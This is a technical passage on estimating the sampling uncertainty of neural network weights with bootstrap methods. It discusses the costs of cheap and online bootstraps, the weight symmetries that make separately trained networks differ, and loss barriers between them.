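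Memory is less of an obstacle than it looks, because an analyst who only wants standard errors does not have to keep every replica. The analyst can keep a running average and a running sum of squared deviations for each weight, and delete each replica after updating them. Without this method, storage grows with the number of replicas. At four bytes per weight, one copy of the ResNet-18 takes 44 megabytes and 200 copies take 8.8 gigabytes. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a language model with about a trillion parameters takes about 2 terabytes and 200 copies take about 400 terabytes.

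The full covariance matrix for P parameters has P² entries, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ for the ResNet-18. The matrix is symmetric, so only about half of the entries need to be stored, but these still take up about 240 terabytes. For a trillion parameters, the matrix would take up about a trillion terabytes.

Storing the covariance matrix would also be pointless, because B replicas vary in at most B − 1 independent directions. A matrix estimated from 200 replicas of the ResNet-18 assigns zero variance to all but 199 of 11 million independent directions. The estimate is still right on average for any direction chosen in advance, such as a single weight. But an analyst who searches the matrix for the directions that the data determine best will mostly find directions in which the replicas happened not to vary. The variance of a prediction is easier to estimate by running each replica on the input and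 taking the variance of the outputs.

### Separating data from seed

To separate the effects of data and seed, Jain and Bates train B networks with different seeds on each of B reweighted datasets. They also train B networks on the original data for comparison, for a total of B² + B. For CIFAR-10 they used B = 25, which required 650 networks and, at 30 minutes per run, 325 hours of training. For ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images, they used B = 10, which required 110 networks and, at 8 hours per run, 880 hours. They estimate that repeating the study five times to get error bars would take roughly 13,000 networks over four tasks, which they call computationally prohibitive. If each run cost $100 million, the 110-network design would cost $11 billion and the 650-network design $65 billion.

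In principle, two seeds per resample are enough to separate the data variance from the seed variance. The differences within pairs give the seed variance, and subtracting half of it from the variance of the pair averages leaves the data variance. This estimate is very noisy when the seed variance is large. For a weight whose seed variance is ten times its data variance, with normal variation from both, 25 pairs (50 networks) estimate the data variance with a relative error of about 220%. The design with 25 seeds on each of 25 resamples reduces the error to about 40%, while using the same 625 runs for pairs gives an error of over 60%. A weight that depends mostly on the seed therefore needs many runs under either design.

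### Few replicas and wider intervals

Lam's "cheap bootstrap" accepts a poor estimate of the standard error and widens the interval to allow for it. The interval is

ŵ ± t_B S, where S² = (1/B) Σ_b (ŵ*_b − ŵ)²

The interval uses the replicas' distances from the original fit, not from their own average. For a 95% interval, t_B is the 97.5% point of Student's t-distribution with B degrees of freedom. It is 12.7 for one replica, 4.30 for two and 2.23 for ten, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution.

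The method relies on the usual large-sample theory, in which ŵ* − ŵ has approximately the same normal distribution for every dataset, with the same variance as ŵ − w₀. The replicas' deviations from ŵ are therefore approximately independent of the error in ŵ. Dividing ŵ − w₀ by S cancels the unknown variance and leaves a ratio with a t-distribution. This argument works for any fixed B, including B = 1, whereas the conventional one needs many replicas to estimate the bootstrap distribution accurately.

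For the five numbers 2, 4, 4, 6 and 9, the fit was 5 and two of the possible replicas were 6 and 4. These give S = 1 and an interval of 5 ± 4.3. The first replica alone gives 5 ± 12.7. Five observations are too few for the theory, but the example shows how using fewer replicas can widen the interval. Lam calculated that the average 95% interval is 417% wider with one replica than with unlimited replicas. The excess falls to 95% with two, 25% with five and 11% with ten. With one replica the width is also erratic, because it is proportional to the distance between just two fits. In Lam's simulation with the exponential distribution, the coverage stayed between 92% and 94% for every number of replicas tested from 1 to 50.

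Five or ten replicas therefore look like a sensible compromise for a model that takes a lot of compute to fit and satisfies the assumptions. *Bootstrap in High Dimension with Low Computation* (2022) extends the method to problems where the number of parameters grows nearly as fast as the dataset. A network with hundreds of weights per training example is still far outside that range.

Lam also adapts the method to deep ensembles, where the conventional bootstrap has to train a whole ensemble on every resample. In one experiment, each ensemble had five networks, trained on 200 artificial observations. The interval widths for a prediction had roughly settled by three or four resamples, which means 20 or 25 networks including the original ensemble. This is far fewer than 650, but the interval measures a different quantity, the combined effect of data and seed on the ensemble's average prediction,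 and does not separate the two. Stable widths also do not establish that the intervals cover the true value.

A more recent version is designed for accuracy. The coverage of ordinary two-sided bootstrap intervals differs from its nominal level by an amount proportional to 1/n. The studentized bootstrap, which divides each replica's displacement by that replica's own standard error, can reduce this to 1/n². Without a formula for the standard error, the analyst has to bootstrap each replica too. In *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap*, He, Lam and Yan (2026) prove that about five inner resamples per replica are enough to keep the improvement. With 1,000 outer replicas, this takes 6,000 fits, compared with 101,000 for 100 inner resamples. This saves a lot of time for a model that fits in a second, but 6,000 fits are still far too many for most networks.

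### Less data per replica

Another way to save is to make each refit cheaper. Ordinary resampling does not help much here, since a resample still contains about 63% of the distinct observations. Kleiner and colleagues proposed the "bag of little bootstraps" in 2014, which works as follows:

1. Draw a small subset of s observations without replacement.
2. Draw n observations with replacement from that subset, where n is the size of the full dataset.
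3. Fit the model to them, and repeat step 2 to get a set of replicas.
4. Compute the interval's endpoints from these replicas, then repeat everything with other subsets and average the endpoints.

Each replica has the total weight of a full dataset, so its variance needs no rescaling, but the computer processes only s distinct observations. In a linear regression with 100 coefficients and 100,000 observations, Lam used subsets of 1,000. With one subset and five replicas, conventional intervals covered the true coefficient 69% of the time, while cheap bootstrap intervals covered it 95% of the time.

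The same rule, s = n^0.6, would give CIFAR-10 subsets of about 660 images, each counted about 76 times. A linear model with 100 coefficients can get a reasonable fit from 1,000 observations, but a ResNet-18 trained on 660 images would largely memorise them, and its minimum might not resemble the minimum for all 50,000. The method measures how far the fit moves around the subset's minimum and assumes that the fit to the full data would move in the same way. The saving in compute is also uncertain, because each pass over the data would take about 1/76 of the compute but training may need many more passes.

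### Replicas that train alongside the model

Fang and colleagues proposed an online bootstrap in 2018 for models trained by stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that also trains networks. It keeps B extra copies of the model. When an observation arrives, the main copy takes its usual step, and every other copy takes a step of its own with the gradient multiplied by a random factor:

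w*_t = w*_{t−1} − η_t V_t ∇ℓ_t(w*_{t−1})

Here η_t is the step size, ℓ_t is the loss on the new observation, and V_t has mean 1 and variance 1. The factors act as resampling weights. At the end, the analyst averages each copy's position over all its steps and compares the averages. The method suits streaming data because it needs only one pass and does not have to store the data, but it does not reduce the number of gradient computations. Lam and Wang (2023) point out in *Cheap Bootstrap for Fast Uncertainty Quantification of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that Fang and colleagues used 200 copies for linear regressions with 10 or 20 parameters, which took about 200 times the computation of the original run.

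Lam and Wang combine the online copies with the t-interval and find that three copies are enough for good coverage in their regression experiments. Together with the main run, the three copies take four times as much computation as ordinary training. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) modifies Fang and colleagues' interval differently, also to keep its coverage without many replicas.

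Lam and Wang's guarantee requires strong convexity, meaning that the loss on each observation must curve upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. Under this and some further conditions, the averaged run has the same sandwich covariance as the exact minimiser. A deep network's loss is not convex, and the loss on one observation cannot curve upwards in millions of directions. Some later guarantees cover non-convex losses, but *Gaussian Approximation and Multiplier Bootstrap for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that earlier work typically proves the intervals valid only in the limit, which leaves open how much data they need.

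### One network in place of many

Shin, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bootstrapper*, tried to avoid the refits altogether by training a single network that takes the bootstrap weights as an input. They divide the training examples into as many blocks as there are features entering the network's last layer. A ResNet-18 has 512 such features, so for CIFAR-10 each block would contain about 98 images. At the start of every pass through the data, they draw one random weight per block from a Dirichlet distribution, as in the Bayesian bootstrap. Each weight multiplies the losses of the examples in its block and also one of the features. The network learns to change its output according to how the examples are weighted.

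After training, each new draw of weights produces a new set of predictions. Only the last layer has to run again, so extra replicas take almost no extra time. For the CIFAR-10 test images, 100 sets of predictions took 1.9 seconds. Monte Carlo dropout, which gets varied predictions by switching off random units, took 112 seconds because it reruns the whole network each time.

In a regression test with a small network and a simple problem, the 95% bands from the Neural Bootstrapper covered the true curve almost 95% of the time, much like bands from 1,000 separately trained networks. The coverage of Monte Carlo dropout sometimes fell below 70%. Other results suggest that the Neural Bootstrapper does not reproduce the bootstrap exactly. On a task with rotated handwritten digits, a single ordinary bootstrap replica misclassified 22.6% of the test images, while one generated replica misclassified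 17.9%. Averaging 25 replicas reduced these rates to 18.6% and 14.5%. Shin and colleagues count the lower error as an advantage, which it is for prediction, but replicas that followed the bootstrap distribution faithfully would have had the same error as the real ones.

Shin and colleagues prove that one weight per block of examples gives the same answer in large samples as one weight per example, but the proof assumes that the ordinary bootstrap already works for the network. Generating more replicas cannot correct errors in what the single network has learned. Since all the replicas share one set of trained parameters, the method gives a spread of predictions but no sampling variance for those parameters.

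### Which minimum each replica reaches

Methods that do refit the parameters, even with little compute, still depend on where each fit ends up, and extra replicas can make the answer worse. In the model that predicts w², the minima were at about ±2.24, and the standard deviation within one basin was about 0.24. If one refit in 50 ends in the other basin, ten replicas have an 82% chance of all staying in the first basin and giving a standard error near 0.24. With 200 replicas, that chance falls below 2%, and the standard error approaches 0.67. The larger B estimates the replicas' total spread more precisely, but most of that spread comes from the distance between the minima.

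If half the refits end in each basin, the variance estimate stabilizes unusually fast. Nearly every replica is about the same distance from the overall average, so ten replicas already give an estimate close to the inflated variance calculated earlier. An analyst who adds replicas until the estimate stops changing would stop early and report that inflated variance. The cheap bootstrap does not correct for this, since its t-distribution assumes that ŵ* − ŵ and ŵ − w₀ have the same variance.

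*Online Bootstrap Inference with Nonconvex Stochastic Gradient Descent Estimator* (2023) deals with the problem by estimating the covariance only from replicas that finish within a fixed distance of the main run. Its guarantee is conditional on the minimum that the main run approaches. In the w² example, a cut-off of 1 would work well, because it is about four times the local standard deviation and less than a quarter of the distance between the minima. For a deep network, the analyst would have to know both scales before choosing the cut-off. If only one replica in ten finished close enough, 50 usable replicas would take 500 runs, and if none did, the covariance could not be estimated.

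## Why do separately trained networks end with different parameters?

In the model that predicts w², the minima at about 2.24 and −2.24 give the same prediction. Networks have enormous numbers of equivalent minima like these, so two runs can end far apart in parameter space and still compute the same function. But separately trained networks usually compute somewhat different functions too. It is hard to tell how much of the distance between their parameters comes from equivalent minima and how much from differences in function, because some of the obvious measurements are consistent with either explanation.

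### Different weights, same function

A network with one hidden layer of M units, or neurons, computes

f(x) = Σₘ vₘ relu(uₘ · x)

where uₘ holds the input weights of neuron m, vₘ is its output weight, and relu(z) = max(z, 0) is a common activation function. This version has no biases, which keeps the algebra short.

As in the small networks described earlier, the M neurons in any hidden layer of a deeper network can be put in any of M! orders without changing the function, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count more than 10³⁴⁹⁸ orderings for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, and about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. All of these orderings fit the data equally well, so which one a run ends with depends on its seed.

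The sign flips described earlier apply to activation functions such as tanh, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). ReLU networks have a rescaling symmetry instead. For any positive λ, relu(λz) = λ relu(z), so multiplying a neuron's input weights by λ and dividing its output weight by λ doesn't change the network's function. Varying λ therefore gives a continuous curve of equivalent weights.

In the model f(x) = w₁w₂x, which has the same symmetry, the starting weights determine where on the curve a run stops. Suppose training moves downhill in very small steps, and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product w₁w₂. Then w₁ changes at the rate −w₂g and w₂ at the rate −w₁g, so w₁² − w₂² changes at the rate −2w₁w₂g + 2w₁w₂g = 0. If the best-fitting slope is 6, a run that starts at (1, 1) ends at about (2.45, 2.45), while one that starts at (2, 1) ends at about (2.77, 2.16). Both runs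 use the same data and find the same function. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) show in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* that some symmetries of deeper networks also keep certain quantities constant during this idealised training, but others do not.

Many practitioners use weight decay, a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which removes the freedom to rescale. If a neuron's input weights have squared length A and its output weight has square B, multiplying the input weights by s and dividing the output weight by s changes the penalty from A + B to s²A + B/s². This has a single minimum, where the two terms are equal. With the penalty, both runs in the example end with w₁ = w₂.

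### An example with two neurons

The penalty does nothing about the ordering. Take the function f(x) = 2 relu(x) + relu(−x), which has slope 2 to the right of zero and slope −1 to the left. A network can represent it with two neurons, whose input and output weights are (√2, √2) and (−1, 1). Within each neuron the two weights have equal squares, so the penalty is as small as possible. The neurons can come in either order:

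| | u₁ | v₁ | u₂ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordering | 1.41 | 1.41 | −1 | 1 |
| The other ordering | −1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Variance if both are equally likely | 1.46 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 0.04 |

The four variances add up to exactly 3. The function is the same in both rows, so its variance is 0 at every input.

If the network has a third neuron it doesn't need, that neuron can take over any share of the first neuron's contribution, and the penalty doesn't determine the share either. If the first neuron keeps a share c and the third takes 1 − c, their weights are √c(√2, √2) and √(1 − c)(√2, √2). Together they contribute 2c relu(x) + 2(1 − c) relu(x) = 2 relu(x), and their squared weights add up to 4c + 4(1 − c) = 4, so neither the function nor the penalty depends on c. If c is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the variances of these four weights add up to 4/9, even when the order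 of the neurons is fixed.

### Further symmetries

In statistical terms, the weights are only partially identified. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that, for networks in general, the data can at most identify the whole set of weights that give the same function. One could then pick a standard member of each set, ideally so that similar functions get similar weights, but this requires knowing all the symmetries.

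For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the list is complete. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu, in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks*, prove that reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries outside certain degenerate cases. One such case is a pair of neurons whose input weights are positive multiples of each other, which allows the splitting described above. Another involves neurons that are active on opposite sides of the same boundary. Since relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, such a pair can act as a linear function, and several pairs can cancel. For two inputs x and y, the six-neuron network

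relu(x) − relu(−x) + relu(y) − relu(−y) − relu(x + y) + relu(−x − y)

equals x + y − (x + y) = 0 everywhere. Multiplying all six output weights by the same number has no effect.

Deeper networks have more ways to change their parameters without changing their function. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so a neuron in the next layer with only positive input weights is always active and behaves linearly. Many ways of mixing two such neurons leave the network's function unchanged. Petzka and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found that roughly half of each neuron's input weights were negative, which suggests that this case is rare. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed networks in which every pair of consecutive layers has only the ordinary symmetries but the network as a whole has others. They completely described the symmetries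 of three-layer networks with a bottleneck, but nobody has done so for deep ReLU networks in general.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a large continuous family of symmetries in their attention layers. An attention head scores how relevant one position in a text is to another by multiplying their vectors x and y by matrices Q and K and taking the dot product, (Qx)ᵀ(Ky) = xᵀQᵀKy. The score depends on Q and K only through the product QᵀK, so replacing Q by RQ and K by (Rᵀ)⁻¹K leaves it unchanged for any invertible matrix R. The matrices that produce and combine the head's outputs have the same freedom. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* compares this kind of freedom in linear networks to the rotation problem in factor analysis, where the data can't determine which of many rotated sets of factors is right.

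The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers of 12 heads, with 64 dimensions per head, so each R has 64² = 4,096 entries. Each head has two such matrices, which gives the model about 1.18 million independent directions in which its weights can move without changing its function. That number is roughly 1% of the model's 124 million parameters. Weight decay limits R to rotations and reflections, which leaves about 580,000 directions.

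### Variance that survives infinite data

More data can't reduce the variance of 3 in the two-neuron example, because both orderings fit any dataset equally well. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) develops this into a theory for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The theory is about the Bayesian posterior distribution of the weights, not their sampling variance. It uses a Gaussian prior, which is equivalent to weight decay.

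Suppose first that the network has exactly as many neurons as the true function needs. As the data grow, the posterior concentrates on one set of neurons in all of its M! orderings, each with equal probability. Writing ωₘ for all the weights of neuron m and ω̄ for their average over neurons, the total variance of the weights approaches

Σₘ ‖ωₘ − ω̄‖²

This formula measures how much the neurons differ from one another and doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. In the two-neuron example, each neuron is at a squared distance of 1.5 from the average, which again gives 3. The theorem excludes that example because it requires that no two neurons have input weights that are multiples of each other, and with one input they always are. But the example is easy to check directly, because one neuron has to handle positive inputs and the other negative ones, and the penalty fixes the scale of each,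 so only the two orderings are possible.

Rügamer then adds surplus neurons. The output of a ReLU neuron bends along one flat boundary, where uₘ · x = 0. A wider network that computes the same function must bend in the same places, so each of its active neurons must have the same boundary as one of the true neurons. Any extra neuron therefore either contributes nothing or provides a share of a true neuron's contribution. The penalty requires a neuron with share cₘ to have √cₘ times the true neuron's weights, as in the example. The shares of each true neuron's contribution can take any values that add up to 1.

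Neither the data nor the prior favours particular shares, so the posterior over them does not narrow as the dataset grows. Rügamer uses a result by Kobialka and colleagues to show that the shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, the family that the Bayesian bootstrap uses for its weights. With five inputs and two neurons dividing one contribution, each share has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.19. In very wide networks, the variance of any single surplus neuron's weights is small, but only because each neuron carries a small share, and the division between the neurons is still undetermined.

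To test this, Rügamer generated data from a network with five inputs and five neurons, then fitted networks with 5, 10, 20 and 40 neurons to datasets of 64 to 16,384 observations. Several samplers drew from the posterior, each starting from a separately trained network. For the five-neuron networks, the variance of the predictions and the variance of the weights within one ordering both went to zero as the data grew, but the variance of the weights across all the samplers stayed constant. In the wider networks, the shares closely followed the predicted distribution in groups of 2 to 14 neurons.

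The samplers hardly ever moved from one ordering to another, so the variance between orderings came from the separately trained starting points. A single sampler would have missed that variance. The result is therefore relevant to ordinary training too. Rügamer notes that, without surplus neurons, the limiting posterior has the same shape as the limiting distribution of a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data with different seeds.

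The theory assumes that the network can represent the true function and that training includes weight decay. It also leaves out the extra symmetries of deeper networks. The Dirichlet distribution depends on the Gaussian prior, and ordinary training may well distribute the shares differently. That would change the remaining variance, but the equivalent weights would still exist.

### The loss barrier

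Symmetry explains why runs could differ even if they all found the same function. To find out whether they do, researchers look at the loss on the straight line between two trained networks. If w_A and w_B have about the same loss, the loss barrier between them is

max L((1 − λ)w_A + λw_B) − ½[L(w_A) + L(w_B)]

where the maximum is over λ from 0 to 1. A barrier of zero means that the loss never rises above the average of its values at the two ends.

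Two networks can compute the same function even when there is a high barrier between them. In the example, the two networks differ only in the order of their neurons. Halfway between them, both neurons have weights of about (0.21, 1.21), and together they give 0.5 relu(x). This has slope 0.5 to the right of zero, where the slope should be 2, and is flat to the left. With squared error, no noise, and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the loss is zero at both ends and 0.54 in the middle, compared with 0.83 for a network that always predicts zero. Reordering the neurons in one network to match the other removes the barrier.

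### Do the functions differ?

Symmetries never change predictions, so comparing predictions avoids this problem. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared both weights and predictions, mainly using three image networks trained on CIFAR-10. Networks with different starting weights ended with almost orthogonal weight vectors (cosine similarity close to zero). This is weak evidence of a real difference, because the two orderings in the example, (√2, √2, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, √2, √2), are exactly orthogonal and give the same function.

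The predictions are better evidence, because relabelling or rescaling neurons can't account for differences in them. Networks from different runs disagreed about the labels of images much more than snapshots from the same run did. Fort and colleagues also gave networks trained on CIFAR-10 some photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in the training data. A measure of the difference between the networks' predicted probabilities was 0.384 for independent runs and 0.153 for snapshots of one run.

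The runs still shared some of their mistakes. If two networks are each right about 90% of the time on a ten-class problem and their mistakes are unrelated, they should disagree on about 19% of images. Fort and colleagues calculated this upper limit for their own networks and found that independent runs disagreed less often than this.

They also varied the starting weights and the batch order separately. Both made the predictions differ, but the starting weights mattered more. The effect of the batch order grew with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In the language-model experiment described earlier, the two had nearly equal effects on the loss. These results are compatible because networks with the same loss can make different predictions. Even with the same starting weights and batches, two runs on a graphics processor did not give exactly the same predictions,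 probably because such processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. On Google's TPU chips, repeated runs gave identical predictions.

### Copies that share a start

Two networks with the same starting weights begin with their neurons in the same order, so they might end close together. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* by training two copies of a network on the same data, but with a different batch order and different random alterations to the images, such as crops. They measured the classification error at 30 points on the line between the two sets of trained weights. They called the network stable if the error rose less than 2 percentage points above the average error of the two ends.

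Only the smallest network, trained on MNIST, was stable from the start. For the larger networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing, even though the copies shared the same starting weights.

Sharing the first part of training was. Frankle and colleagues trained one network for a while before copying it, and varied the time at which they made the copies:

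| Network | Dataset | Shared training needed for stability on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |

Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments, this time training the copies for the full length after the split, and the barriers were indistinguishable from before. Something about the state of the network early in training limits where it can end. *Model Merging* (2026) summarises the finding by saying that the outcome is from then on confined to a fixed, linearly connected region. Measured on the training images, the ImageNet networks took longer to become stable, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any of the splitting times tested.

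Copies with a low barrier between them could still be far apart and compute different functions. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, copies made just as the network became stable ended more than half as far from each other as the network travels during all of training. For ResNet-50 the figure was about a quarter. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the number of images that two copies classified differently was roughly the same regardless of when they were split. Frankle and colleagues saw no relationship between this number and the barrier, so two networks in the same low-error region can disagree about as often as two with a high barrier between them.

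The experiment doesn't establish what causes the barriers between early copies. Frankle and colleagues compared the networks without reordering their neurons. Different batches early in training could lead the same neuron to take on different roles in the two copies, in which case part of the barrier would come from the order of the neurons.

### Reordering one network to match another

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the order of the neurons explains nearly all of the difference between separately trained networks. Most solutions found by ordinary training, they proposed, would have no barriers between them if their neurons were put in the right order. As evidence, they compared the barriers between independently trained networks with those between randomly reordered copies of one network, and could not distinguish the two statistically. Ainsworth and colleagues point out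 that this does not settle the question, because the same result would appear if there were many different families of solutions, with barriers both within and between them.

A better test is to find the right order and see whether the barrier goes away. Ainsworth and colleagues tried three ways of doing so:

- Activation matching runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs up neurons whose outputs are similar.
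- Weight matching looks only at the weights, and reorders one network to bring its weight vector as close as possible to the other's.
- The third method trains the ordering itself, using gradients to lower the loss at the midpoint between the networks.

Weight matching is the most useful of these in practice, because it is fast and needs no data. Finding the best ordering of the neurons in every layer at once is computationally intractable for networks with more than one hidden layer. But if the other layers are held fixed, finding the best ordering for one layer is a standard assignment problem, like allocating workers to jobs, which computers can solve quickly. The algorithm goes through the layers in random order, solves this problem for each and repeats until nothing changes. It took 3 seconds for a network with three layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for ResNet-50. When Ainsworth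 and colleagues randomly reordered a network's neurons, the algorithm recovered the exact reordering after three or four passes in the handful of cases they tried. The third method gave somewhat lower barriers but was far slower.

On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier between independently trained networks. On CIFAR-10, two ResNet-20s of the usual size still had a barrier between them after weight matching, but it shrank as Ainsworth and colleagues widened the networks, and eventually reached zero. On ImageNet, they matched a downloaded ResNet-50 to one they had trained themselves, which lowered the barrier by 67%. The network at the midpoint between the two classified 51% of images correctly, compared with 1.4% for an earlier matching method and about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

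The successes are strong evidence because each one produces an ordering that removes the barrier. The failures are harder to interpret, because the algorithm may have missed a better ordering, the remaining barrier may come from a different symmetry, or the two networks may be in separate basins. Nobody can rule out the first explanation with 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ orderings to check, and Ainsworth and colleagues concede that the conjecture is essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width.

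Several known failures do not look like bad luck in the search. Matching did not work early in training, and on MNIST it failed for one type of network and for some learning rates. It also failed for ConvNeXt, an image network whose design allows unusually few orderings. The barrier therefore depends on training as well as architecture.

Ainsworth and colleagues also built two networks that no reordering of neurons can connect without a barrier. Both networks have two hidden layers of two neurons and correctly classify every point in the plane by whether it has x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. One computes whether x₂ > 0 in its first layer and whether x₁ < 0 in its second, and the other does the reverse. All four reorderings leave a barrier because a permutation can't move a neuron from one layer to another. They set the weights by hand, so the example doesn't contradict the conjecture, which is about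 trained networks. But it does show that the conjecture, if true, depends on training and isn't a general fact about loss landscapes.

### Matching many networks, and matching transformers

A bootstrap has many replicas, so pairwise matching is not quite enough. Ainsworth and colleagues handle several networks by repeatedly reordering each one to match the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that before the networks are aligned, their average may lie between basins, where the loss is high, which makes it a poor target. It proposes instead merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. This takes more computation, and it produces a single merged network rather than a set of aligned ones, because each stage replaces every pair with its average.

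The original procedure did work on a small problem. Ainsworth and colleagues trained five networks on MNIST, matched their neurons and averaged their weights. The averaged network had a test loss of 0.073, compared with 0.111 to 0.153 for the five. However, its training loss was 0.014, while theirs were zero to four decimal places, and it classified 98.3% of test images correctly, compared with 98.5% to 98.7% for the five. If the five had differed only in the order of their neurons, a perfect matching would have made them identical and averaging would have changed nothing.

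Permutations are also too limited for transformers. Ainsworth and colleagues say their implementation can handle attention layers, but they tested it on simpler networks and image networks such as ResNets. Reordering the 64 dimensions of an attention head is just one special choice of the matrix R. If the heads of two GPT-2 models differ by a rotation, the heads compute exactly the same thing, but no reordering will make their weights agree. A method for aligning transformers has to search over continuous families of matrices as well as orderings, and it must also match up the heads, which can come in any order within a layer.

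### One basin or many?

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, says that networks trained from different seeds end in distinct basins with high barriers between them, a view that Fort and colleagues made popular. Ainsworth and colleagues argue instead that loss landscapes often contain nearly a single basin, and that the seemingly separate basins are copies of it with the hidden units reordered.

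These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Fort and colleagues use "mode" to mean a distinct function, whereas Ainsworth and colleagues are concerned with the loss. A wide region of low loss can contain many functions that fit the training data about equally well but disagree on other inputs. The copies that Frankle and colleagues made after the network became stable are an example, as are the five matched networks. Disagreement between runs' predictions is therefore not evidence against a single basin, and it would remain even if there were one.

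There is good evidence that wide networks trained on small image datasets lie in a single basin once their units are reordered, but this is unproven for networks of ordinary width. The ImageNet result suggests that ordering accounts for at least two-thirds of the barrier, but it comes from one pair of networks, and the remaining barrier still reduced accuracy by about a third. An analyst with ordinary-sized networks therefore can't assume that reordering will bring them into one basin.

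Curved paths between trained networks make the word "basin" less clear. In 2018, groups led by Garipov and Draxler independently found that paths of almost constant low loss connect separately trained networks, even where the straight line between them crosses a high barrier. Researchers call this mode connectivity. In the model f(x) = w₁w₂x, for example, the weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) both give a slope of 6. Their midpoint, (1.5, 4.5), gives a slope of 6.75, but every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 6 gives the same function.

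Surplus neurons can even connect different orderings of the same neurons. Suppose the two-neuron example has a third neuron with zero weights. The first neuron's contribution can move gradually to the third, by changing the shares as before. The second's can then move to the first, and the third's to the second. The two original neurons have now changed places without changing the function or the penalty at any point. But the path runs through points where a neuron's weights are exactly zero, and Rügamer argues that a sampler moving in small, smooth steps will almost never reach such points. Training may therefore never follow a low-loss path between two networks, even if one exists.

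The function usually does change along the paths between real networks. Fort and colleagues built one such path by taking points on the straight line between two trained networks and adjusting each point to lower the training loss. Accuracy was nearly constant along the path, but the predictions gradually changed from one network's to the other's.

Here, two networks are in the same basin if the loss barrier on the straight line between their weight vectors is close to zero. This test is the more useful one for parameter uncertainty because the average of two weight vectors lies on that line, and the quadratic approximation around a minimum assumes that the loss curves gently along straight lines. If a basin were any connected region of low loss, nearly all the networks that researchers have checked for such connections would share one, and the distance between basins would mean very little.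 Reordering a network's neurons can change the result of the straight-line test, so the result describes two particular weight vectors, not the functions they compute.

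## What does the spread of the replicas then measure?

When replicas can end in different basins, two replicas can differ both in where they sit within a basin and in which basin they reached. The law of total variance separates these effects. Let K be the basin where a replica w* ends, and let μ_K be the average position of the replicas that end in that basin. Then

Var(w*) = E[ Var(w* | K) ] + Var(μ_K)

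The first term is the average variance within basins. The second is the variance of the basin centres, with each centre counted once for each replica that lands in its basin. For a network, Var can stand for the sum of the variances of all the weights.

The same split applies to distances. Brito uses the fact that the mean squared distance between two independent replicas is twice their variance. Substituting the decomposition gives

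E‖w₁* − w₂*‖² = 2 E[ Var(w* | K) ] + E‖μ_K₁ − μ_K₂‖²

where K₁ and K₂ are the basins of the two replicas. The last term is the mean squared inter-basin distance, which counts as zero for a pair in the same basin.

### An example with two minima

Suppose a model predicts |w| for every case, and the 1,000 outputs in its training data have an average of 1 and a variance of 2.5. The squared-error loss then has minima at w = −1 and w = 1, which both give the same prediction. A resample with average ȳ* moves the minima to −ȳ* and ȳ*. The local uncertainty in w is therefore the standard deviation of ȳ*, which is √(2.5/1,000) = 0.05.

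If the starting sign is random, half of the replicas end on each side of zero, and their variance is 0.05² + 1² = 1.0025. The standard deviation is about 1.001, or twenty times the local uncertainty.

With 100,000 outputs, the local uncertainty falls to 0.005, but the standard deviation of the replicas is still about 1, which is now 200 times too large. Only the within-basin term shrinks as 1/√n, as standard errors usually do, because the distance between the minima does not depend on the amount of data.

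Even a few replicas in the second basin can add substantially to the variance. If a fraction p of the replicas end there, at distance d from the first basin, the between-basin variance is p(1 − p)d². Here d = 2, so with 1,000 observations this term equals the local variance when only one replica in 1,600 ends in the second basin. With 100,000 observations, the two are equal when only one in 160,000 does.

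### Averages, intervals and pairs

The average of the replicas in this example is close to 0, where the model predicts 0 instead of 1. The loss there is 3.5, compared with 2.5 at either minimum, and no point between the minima has a higher loss.

A normal 95% interval around that average runs from −1.96 to 1.96. About 95% of the runs end in two short stretches around −1 and 1, which together make up a tenth of the interval. Centring the interval on an original fit of 1 gives −0.96 to 2.96, which excludes the other minimum, at −1, but includes 2.9, where the model would predict nearly three times the right value. Lam's cheap bootstrap measures distances from the original fit, so with many replicas its standard error would be larger, about 1.42. The percentile method gives −1.08 to 1.08, which ends near the minima but still includes everything between them.

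With only two replicas, the estimated standard deviation is |w₁* − w₂*|/√2. Half the time, both replicas are in the same basin and the estimate is usually below 0.1. When they are in different basins, it is about 1.41. The corresponding variance estimate averages to the correct value, 1.0025, but no single pair gives a value near it.

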